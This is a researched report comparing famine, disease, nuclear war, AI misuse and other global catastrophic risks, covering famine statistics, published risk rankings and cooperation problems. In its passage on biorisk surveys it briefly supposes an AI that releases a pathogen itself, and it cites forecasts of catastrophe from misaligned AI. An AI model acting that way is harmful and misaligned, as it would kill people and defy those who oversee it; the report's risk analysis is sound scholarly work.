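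Before 2024 the IPC had confirmed only three famines, one in Somalia and two in South Sudan. In July 2024 it found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in the Sudanese region of Darfur. In August 2025 it confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, and IPC's *Sudan* (2025) found that the Sudanese towns of El Fasher and Kadugli were in famine that September. By May 2026 the IPC no longer classified any part of Sudan as in famine, according to WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026), but conditions have worsened since. In October, allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported that surveys of two camps in South Darfur had found 38 and 30.8 percent of children acutely malnourished. In late November, FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) warned of a risk of famine in 13 areas of Sudan.

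An area may have no famine classification simply because nobody could collect the data. The IPC had too little information to classify the besieged Sudanese town of Dilling, where conditions resembled those in Kadugli, or North Gaza, where they were probably as bad as in Gaza Governorate or worse.

Far more people go hungry than live in famine areas. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026*, from the UN food agencies FAO and WFP, counts 266 million people in 47 countries and territories who faced acute hunger in 2025. The least severe cases include families who sell their tools or animals to buy food, and the most severe are the 1.4 million people in the category called Catastrophe. The total was lower than in 2024 mainly because the report covered fewer countries. The share of the studied population facing acute hunger rose slightly, from 22.7 to 22.9 percent, and has nearly doubled since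 2016.

### The long fall in famine deaths

Famine used to kill many more people. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The average fell from about 1.3 million deaths a year to about 170,000, while the world's population grew several times over.

Higher crop yields, rising incomes, better medicine and improved transport all helped reduce famine deaths. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) compares two droughts in northern China with similar weather. The one in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people. The one in the 1920s killed far fewer, about half a million, partly because new transport links could bring in relief.

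The decline has stopped for now. Famines killed over a million people between 2020 and 2023, or more than 250,000 a year, according to Our World in Data (2025). These totals leave out famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people. They are also rough. High and low estimates for the famines in North Korea in the 1990s and in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 differ by several million deaths.

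### War and blocked aid

*War Famines* (de Waal and Bell, 2026) defines a great famine as one that kills at least 100,000 people, and reports that North Korea was the last country to suffer one while at peace. It finds that drought or an economic slump no longer causes great famines once a country's income passes about $1,100 per person, in 2011 dollars. War can push a country back below that level, as it did in Syria and Yemen.

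War causes hunger in several ways. Farmers flee before they can plant or harvest, fighting destroys markets and roads, and traders stay away. Relief agencies can make up for a failed harvest if they can reach the people affected, as in Niger in 2005, when they prevented a marked rise in deaths. But an army that surrounds a town can keep out both traders and aid. The *Sudan Food Security Outlook* (2025) from FEWS NET, an American-funded famine warning service, attributes the famines in El Fasher and Kadugli to "protracted, extreme siege conditions".

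Gaza shows that restoring access to food can reduce hunger faster than any new crop or technology could. About 641,000 people there, nearly a third of the population, were in Catastrophe in August and September 2025. After the October ceasefire let in more aid and commercial food, the number fell to just over 100,000, and analysts expected it to drop to 1,900 by December.

War doesn't always lead to mass starvation, and De Waal and Bell count roughly one great famine for every ten wars. Hunger also has causes other than war. Of the people who faced acute hunger in 2025, 147 million lived in countries where conflict was the main cause, 88 million where it was extreme weather and 30 million where it was economic trouble. The El Niño now building in the Pacific, which could be among the strongest on record, will test whether relief can still stop bad harvests from turning into famine. Funding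 for food aid in the five places of greatest concern fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025.

### Famine, disease and AI misuse compared

Malaria and tuberculosis kill more people than famine. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024 and tuberculosis about 1.23 million. The table lists these deaths beside Righetti's main scenario for AI-assisted biological attacks by lone wolves.

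| | Deaths per year | Chance of any deaths next year | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Over 250,000 (2020–2023) | Close to 100% | Surveys and population estimates, poor in war zones | Food and medical care, if aid can get through |
| Malaria | 610,000 | 100% | Health records, surveys and models | Bed nets, drugs and vaccines, tested in large trials |
| Tuberculosis | 1.23 million | 100% | Health records, surveys and models | Antibiotics, which cure most patients |
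| Epidemic started by a lone wolf with AI help | 12,000 extra (median); about 50,000 extra (mean) | About 1% | A model that relies heavily on expert judgement | Safeguards and synthesis screening, with effects that experts can only forecast |

All three present dangers have higher expected annual deaths than the AI scenario. But the top of Righetti's 90 percent range, 305,000 deaths a year, exceeds the recent toll from famine, and the scenario covers only one kind of misuse.

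Famines and AI-assisted epidemics differ more in the quality of the evidence about them than in their possible death tolls. Historians' estimates of the deaths from a single famine may differ by millions, but historians have no doubt that famines happen or that food prevents them. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI-assisted epidemics or about how well precautions against them would work.

Donors who want to be sure of saving lives would do better to pay for bed nets against malaria than for famine relief. How to treat a starving child is well understood, but money alone can't get aid through a siege, so reaching people depends on cooperation as much as funding.

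### Should certain suffering come first?

The best-known argument for helping people who are starving now is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Singer argues that people should prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. For example, anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. He also argues that it makes no moral difference how far away the person in need is.

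Under this principle, deaths that are certain don't take priority over deaths that are only possible, because a vaccine stockpile can also prevent something very bad. Putting famine first requires a further reason, and there are at least three.

One consideration is fairness. Suppose a government can either save 100 people who will otherwise die, or protect 10,000 people who each have a 1 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 100 either way, but each of the 100 faces a far higher risk of death, and many people think that gives them a stronger claim to help. But if the 10,000 all face the same disaster, which would kill either all of them or none, then each of them will lose as much as each of the 100 if it happens.

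Aid workers can also learn from results. If a feeding programme fails, children stay thin, and staff can see this and change the programme. A programme to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI could be useless for twenty years without anyone noticing, because there is usually no catastrophe whether it works or not.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries' focus on existential risk for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", much of it in poorer countries. This is a fair complaint about whose views count in setting priorities, but a weaker argument against preventing epidemics, which would probably kill many people in the same countries.

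Averages over quiet years leave out the worst events, as the history of famine shows. China's Great Leap Forward famine killed about 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, almost a quarter of all famine deaths in the century to 1970. An estimate of the danger based on the few years before it would have been far too low. Catastrophic misuse of AI could likewise cause few deaths for decades, then kill more people in one event than in all those years combined. People who give weight to future lives have a further reason to care about the most extreme outcomes.

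The other part of the reply is that AI misuse is more neglected than famine. But famine has become more neglected since 2022 because of cuts to food aid, and AI developers have their own commercial reasons to pay for safeguards. The comparison has to be between particular projects, not whole causes.

Charity evaluators estimate that malaria prevention saves a life for roughly $5,000, so $100 million would save about 20,000 lives. If AI adds 50,000 expected deaths a year, a $100 million project against misuse would have to remove 4 percent of that extra risk for ten years to do as much good. If AI adds only 12,000, the project would have to remove 17 percent. A campaign that got a major economy to require synthesis screening might manage that, but most research grants probably would not.

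### Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from present harm?

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called for discussion of actual risks instead of "fearmongering narratives". *Big bang, low bar* answers that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both could be right, because a danger that deserves some attention can still get too much.

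Whether it takes too much is partly a factual question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Each participant read either five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about immediate harms such as biased decisions and false information, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter.

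The headlines about existential threats raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

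This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or false information. It is much weaker evidence about budgets, because money a ministry spends on one problem isn't available for another, even if people can worry about both. The experiments also didn't measure spending, laws or the time officials give to each problem. Months of news coverage might have effects that five headlines do not.

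The experiments also compared AI's future harms with its present ones, so they don't show whether fear of AI draws help away from famine. Other explanations for the fall in food aid seem more likely. Experts interviewed in The Irish Times' *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza* (2025) blame smaller aid budgets and governments' weaker commitment to working together.

Campaigners may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do.

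### Starvation after other catastrophes

Famine would also cause most of the deaths in some larger catastrophes, including nuclear war. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated six nuclear wars that produced different amounts of smoke. They used a climate model to estimate the drop in temperature, sunlight and rain, and then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce. They then calculated how many people that food could keep alive if international food trade stopped.

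| War | Smoke in the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In these three wars, hunger threatens 9 to 15 times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of the people at risk of hunger live in countries that took no part. The amount of smoke is the most disputed input, but the results also depend on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assume no trade and only limited changes to what people grow and eat, so the last column is better read as a warning of what could happen if people did little to adapt than as a forecast.

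A long failure of infrastructure could also cause famine, because modern farms need fuel, fertiliser and pesticides that factories make with electricity. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, examines a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure, listing a cyberattack among the possible causes. It estimates that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers ration their remaining supplies, and by 35 to 48 percent once those run out. About a third of the world's crop calories now go to animals, so people could make up much of the loss by eating the feed, though moving food to cities without fuel might be harder than growing it.

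AI misuse could also lead to famine by starting a conventional war. If one war in ten causes a great famine, any use of AI that makes conventional wars more common will probably cause more famines.

Some researchers study "resilient foods", which people could produce with little sunlight or after other shocks to farming. The best-known group is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded. These foods include seaweed, potatoes and other cool-weather crops moved towards the tropics, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Florian Jehn and colleagues, several of them at ALLFED, calculated in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024) that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food needs. People could eat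 only part of that, because seaweed contains so much iodine, and the rest would replace animal feed and biofuel.

Nobody has expanded production of any of these foods nearly that fast. The plans also assume that governments would share ships, seed and know-how during the catastrophe. And a food that suits one disaster may be useless in another. Bacterial protein, for example, is made in factories that need electricity, so it would not help if the power failed.

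Preparing for such disasters would only partly help with present famines. Seaweed would not have helped El Fasher, where an army was keeping out ordinary grain. But monitoring hunger, holding food reserves and planning how to distribute rations are useful whether the cause is a drought, a war or a cyberattack. Agreements to keep food exports moving are also useful. In 2007 and 2008, several governments restricted rice exports to protect their own citizens, and the world price roughly tripled within months, although there was no global rice shortage.

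## Published rankings of global dangers and why they disagree

Most of the best-known rankings of global dangers omit both famine and the misuse of AI. They usually cover AI in general, or pandemics, so it is unclear where an AI-assisted attack belongs. They also draw on the views of different people, about different periods and different amounts of harm. In one 2026 survey, respondents ranked AI thirtieth over the next two years and fifth over the next ten.

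### Forecasts of extinction and near-extinction

The table in *The Precipice* (2020) gives Ord's own estimates, not survey results, of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put misaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 each, and asteroids and comets at 1 in a million. He put the total risk at 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that the numbers are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude".

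James Fodor put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005 percent, 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure, although Ord's also covers catastrophes that leave people alive. In his *Critical Review of The Precipice*, Fodor argues that the size of these numbers matters because Ord's main thesis is that humanity is living through a uniquely dangerous period. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thought the risk from climate change was falling and the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

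The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), between June and October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and then tried to persuade one another in teams. Forecasts about dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would answer.

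The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12 and 3 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

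Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put the chance that such pathogens would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.01 percent, and biorisk experts put it at 1 percent, a hundred times higher. The organisers worried that public discussion might give someone dangerous ideas, so they asked about this only in private surveys before and after the tournament and collected no written reasons. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey, but only seven answered the second. The 1 percent is the median of those seven answers, so it is the estimate of the one expert in the middle.

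Those experts' other answers are hard to reconcile with their overall estimate. The median biorisk expert expected no attack with a biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, while superforecasters expected about 0.2 such attacks. Bridget Williams suggests in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that people may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself.

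### How the forecasts have aged

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI systems made on four benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6 percent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

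Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but this doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how worried they were about the long term.

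The mistake affects how to read the 2022 figures. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who answered gave a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, up from the 0.225 percent they had given without that assumption. Their lower estimate therefore included a good deal of doubt that such AI would arrive. Someone who has less doubt now would reach a higher estimate by the superforecasters' own reasoning.

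### Comparisons without probabilities

In RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assess AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The US Congress required an assessment of these six risks in a 2022 law, which defines a global catastrophe as an event that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The researchers reviewed the evidence instead of polling experts, and considered how each risk might change over ten years. They used a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage alongside other measures, including failures of government and damage to ecosystems.

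Willis and colleagues declined to rank the six hazards by probability because the kinds of evidence differ so much. Geologists can date old eruptions and estimate that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent, and there is hardly any data for estimating the risk from AI. Willis and colleagues thought a single column of probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal", so they compared the hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how much of the world each would affect. This approach reflects the evidence fairly, but it gives an official with a limited budget little guidance on what to fund first.

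This assessment covers AI misuse mainly as part of AI's power to make other catastrophes worse, including pandemics and nuclear war. Its pandemics chapter also covers deliberately engineered epidemics.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, bases its ranking on people's impressions. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, it asked over 1,300 people from business, government, academia and elsewhere about 33 risks. It defines a global risk broadly, as anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. The report ranks the risks by severity over two years and over ten, without giving probabilities or numbers of deaths.

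"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The ranking for 2026 itself used a different method, in which each respondent picked one top risk for the year. AI came eighth in that ranking, with 4 percent of respondents picking it. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked low over two years because respondents thought its dangers were still distant, or because they counted them as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and false information. The survey has no separate entry for AI misuse, but cyber insecurity, which includes some of it, came sixth over two years and eighth over ten.

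### A survey that does ask about misuse

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ranking AI misuse itself. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. 272 AI experts from 37 countries took part between September and November 2025. For each AI risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

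The category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Experts estimated a 21.0 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe by 2030, or 12 percent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The 21.0 percent figure was just below the highest, 21.5 percent for "dangerous capabilities", which covers the same abilities whether people misuse them or the AI goes wrong. When every expert chose three top concerns from all 24 risks, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk.

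The 21 percent is far higher than biology experts' estimate for a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The experts whom Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed in 2025 put that chance at 0.3 percent a year, or about 1.5 percent over five years. The Delphi category is much wider, since it also includes wars and cyberattacks, and financial losses alone can qualify. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI harms already cost more than that each year. If respondents added up losses over time, cybercrime that cost $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe after five years, even without any single disaster.

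The format may also have raised the number, because people who divide points among several boxes tend to give each a similar share, and an equal split among five boxes is 20 percent each. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be unusually worried about them. The study is better evidence of how AI specialists rank AI's dangers than of how likely a catastrophe is.

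### Counting the same risk twice, or losing it

If a terrorist started an epidemic with an AI's help, Ord would count it as an engineered pandemic, and RAND could count it under both AI and pandemics. In the Delphi study it fits both weapons and dangerous capabilities, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The tournament's categories also overlapped, because participants who thought AI could cause extinction mentioned biological and nuclear weapons among the means. They may therefore have counted some of the same risk under AI and again under pathogens or nuclear war.

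The risks in a ranking often can't simply be added up. The Delphi experts gave 18 of their 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring from their results that this chance is high, since the experts never estimated it and the outcomes are probably correlated.

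Rankings can also miss risks that fall outside their listed categories. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural events add up to about 0.47 percent, but their median for the total was 1 percent. Part of the gap may arise because medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total, but some of it could come from dangers that had no question of their own. The tournament also didn't count a lasting tyranny unless it killed a tenth of humanity.

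These rankings would be clearer if they sorted deaths by what kills people and then estimated how much of each row depends on AI, but none of them does. If AI misuse were behind half of the superforecasters' 0.8 percent chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, it would account for 0.4 percentage points of that row and add nothing to the total. In Righetti's main scenario, AI is responsible for about 85 percent of the yearly chance that a lone wolf starts an epidemic, but that share is of little use for estimating AI's part in the risks from states or nuclear war.

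### The dangers in common units

Expected annual deaths are the closest thing to a common unit. The superforecasters' figures cover 78 years, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* converts a probability p over the whole period to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78), assuming the risk is the same every year. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, or 0.052 percent a year. Multiplying that by 800 million deaths gives about 420,000 expected deaths a year. In the table, an asterisk marks a number calculated from a source's figures.

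| Danger | Yearly chance of killing a tenth of humanity | Expected annual deaths | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled epidemics | No estimate | About 50,000 extra* (Righetti's scenario; lone wolves only, smaller epidemics included) | No separate estimate |
| All engineered pathogens | 0.010%* | At least 82,000* | 3.3% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.013%* | At least 100,000* | 0.01% |
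| Nuclear war | 0.052%* | At least 420,000* | 0.1% |
| Misaligned AI | No separate estimate; 0.028%* for AI of any kind | At least 220,000* for AI of any kind | 10% |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.00001%*, if a large impact kills that many | 80* on the same assumption | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanoes | At most 0.0006%* | About 5,000* at that rate | 0.01% |
| Famine | No estimate | Over 250,000 (estimated actual deaths, 2020–2023) | Not listed |

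The figures marked "at least" are minimums because they count every catastrophe as killing exactly a tenth of humanity and leave out anything smaller. They also spread the risk evenly over the period, which is inaccurate for AI because superforecasters expected its risk to be lower before 2030. They gave AI a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then, or roughly 0.001 percent a year, which is less than a twentieth of the average in the table.

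The rows for natural disasters are based on more guesswork. Willis and colleagues report that an asteroid about 3 kilometres across, large enough for global devastation, strikes about once in 10 million years. The table assumes it would kill a tenth of humanity, which gives an expected toll of 80 deaths a year. If it killed everyone, the expected toll would be 800. The table's ceiling for supervolcanoes is the superforecasters' estimate for all natural events except disease. The annual chance of a supereruption is 0.0067 percent, about ten times that ceiling, so the superforecasters must have expected most supereruptions to kill less than a tenth of humanity.

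The famine row is the only one that records past deaths. Most of these lists leave famine out because their compilers are looking for new events that could overwhelm civilisation. Willis and colleagues note that cancer kills about 10 million people a year, enough to meet their death threshold, but they exclude it as an existing problem.

The ranking changes if the experts' answers replace the superforecasters'. The AI experts' 12 percent raises the minimum for AI to 1.3 million deaths a year, three times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war. The seven biorisk experts' 3 percent raises the figure for engineered pathogens from 82,000 to about 310,000, which is higher than the figure for famine.

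### Why the rankings disagree

The same people can rank two dangers differently depending on how many deaths the question specifies. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. They also thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity (1 percent versus 0.8 percent), but much less likely to cause extinction.

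The time horizon matters nearly as much. Superforecasters judged nuclear war 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, 2.5 times as likely by 2050 and less than twice as likely by 2100. Nuclear arsenals already existed in 2022, but most of the AI that worried people had not yet been built. The Forum's respondents also ranked AI higher over the longer horizon, moving it from thirtieth to fifth. A ranking for the next five years and one for the rest of the century could therefore both be right while putting AI in very different places.

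The answer also depends on who is asked. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. That might mean the experts understood the subject better or that they had absorbed their friends' opinions, and the results can't show which. The wording of a question can also make a large difference. When the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, the median estimate was 5 percent with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

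Several of these methods also hide the worst outcomes. Medians hide them here, as they did in Righetti's model. If four of seven people say 0.01 percent and the other three say 20 percent, the median is 0.01 percent but the mean is 8.6 percent. Seven of 163 tournament participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, which no amount of evidence could justify. The Delphi study puts a million deaths and the end of humanity in the same category.

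People may also rank dangers differently when deciding how to spend money on them. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but they gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000. In the final survey, they also divided $50 billion for an imaginary world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers, and they gave the largest share to nuclear war. They seem to have thought that AI was the smaller problem but that too little had been spent on it so far.

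### Placements that hold, and placements that don't

Volcanoes, asteroids and similar natural disasters come near the bottom whichever method is used. Ord and the superforecasters put them below nuclear war, AI and engineered disease. The Forum's respondents ranked natural disasters unrelated to weather last among 33 risks over a ten-year period. RAND doesn't rank these risks, but it expects them to stay constant or fall over the next decade while human-made risks rise.

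Ord, the superforecasters and the biorisk experts all rate engineered disease as a greater extinction risk than natural disease. Most extinction forecasts rank AI above both. In September 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI a 3.39 percent chance of causing near-extinction by 2100, compared with 0.07 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.06 percent for nuclear war, according to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a study of solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and misaligned AI, also judged AI the greatest danger. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because forecasters read one another's work, and the tournament's organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates.

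The rankings differ much more on whether nuclear war or engineered pandemics are the greater danger. Ord thought an existential catastrophe was 33 times as likely to come from engineered pandemics as from nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, and Metaculus users rated the two almost equal.

AI misuse has no settled place in these rankings. It is near the top of the Delphi study's list, but its exact position means little because the ranges overlap so much. The range is 15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1 to 24.8 percent for concentration of power. The list also contains only AI risks, so it can't be used to compare misuse with nuclear war or famine.

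The superforecasters' figures give a rough upper limit for AI misuse. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from engineered pathogens and from AI of every kind add up to 2.93 percent. Even if all of that risk came from misuse, misuse would rank below nuclear war, at 4 percent, unless it also caused some of the nuclear wars. But the AI experts' estimate of 12 percent for AI would allow misuse to rank above nuclear war, and the superforecasters answered before they had seen how fast AI would improve.

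## How much cooperation different dangers require

One country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world, but a worldwide campaign to eradicate a virus can fail if the virus still circulates in even one country. Two dangers with similar expected deaths may therefore need very different amounts of cooperation, which affects how much extra effort against them is likely to achieve.

Economists call protection of this kind a global public good. Nobody can exclude other countries from it, and protecting one country doesn't reduce the protection of others, so every country has a reason to let others pay. A national government can overcome this free-riding with taxes and laws, but there is no world government to tax states. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett concludes that agreements between countries have to be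 self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it better to comply than to cheat.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The damage from free-riding depends on how contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. In the table, q is what each country contributes and Q is the protection everyone gets.

| Rule | Formula | Q if three countries contribute 6, 3 and 0 | Example |
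|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Q = Σq | 9 | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | Q = min(q) | 0 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | Q = max(q) | 6 | Deflecting an asteroid |

If the middle country doubled its contribution to 6, Q would rise to 12 under the sum rule and stay the same under the other two.

Climate change follows the sum rule because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Small countries can stay out without doing much harm, but no country emits enough to solve the problem alone. If only a few countries act, heavy industry may move to those that don't. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 free to benefit without contributing. Canada exceeded its limit by more than 30 percent, and the treaty gave it no incentive to comply, as Barrett points out in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*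 (Resources).

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, was much more successful. Once enough countries had signed, it restricted trade with those that stayed out, so joining became the cheaper choice. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, objects that the design of the two treaties can't fully explain the difference, because industry had cheap substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals but nothing comparable for fossil fuels. That seems right, since governments are more willing to threaten sanctions, and to give in to them, when compliance costs little.

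Smallpox killed more than a million people a year when the campaign to eradicate it began. Nearly all of them lived in poor countries, but rich countries also gained from eradication, because they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. The campaign had to succeed everywhere, and it may have depended on a pause in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization had no power to bring about. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could repeat the achievement. Wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

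Hirshleifer found that free-riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. A country that neglects its part of a weakest-link effort lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. In a best-shot problem, each country can hope that another will act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on volunteers and found the predicted pattern. But the theory concerns willingness to contribute, not ability. A government that has lost control of half its territory may be unable to vaccinate people there even if it wants to.

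Barrett is nevertheless confident that somebody would deflect an asteroid if it threatened human extinction, because one country's own benefit would exceed the whole cost, so that country would act even if nobody else paid. NASA showed that one agency can change an asteroid's path when it crashed a spacecraft into a small one in 2022. Hirshleifer's pessimism fits cases where no single country would gain enough to justify paying for the solution alone. New vaccines for tropical diseases are one example, since the rich countries that could develop them rarely suffer from those diseases. An asteroid that would destroy only a poor country's capital might be another.

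### Dangers that depend on restraint

Some protection consists of not doing something, which Barrett calls mutual restraint. His table of public goods, reproduced in AI Impacts (2016), lists the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear tests as examples. Protection against many dangers, including AI misuse, combines restraint with other measures.

The formula for a yearly risk over many years also works with actors in place of years. If each of n actors independently has a chance p of doing the harmful thing, the chance that someone does it is

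1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent for five actors and 63 percent for a hundred. To keep the chance at 5 percent with a hundred actors, p would have to be about twenty times lower, or roughly 0.05 percent.

Incomplete agreements can still help. If 99 of the hundred actors signed and obeyed a ban, the risk would fall from 63 percent to 1 percent. But the actor most likely to refuse is often the one most likely to do harm. If the holdout's chance of doing harm were 50 percent instead of 1 percent, full compliance by the others would lower the total risk only from 82 percent to 50 percent.

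Harm can come from people who all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which each person can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, nobody should act, but the action goes ahead if even one person's estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of acting. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

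In one hypothetical case, twenty countries could each cool the Earth by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. In a real case from 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits, but his release alone was enough to start a plague.

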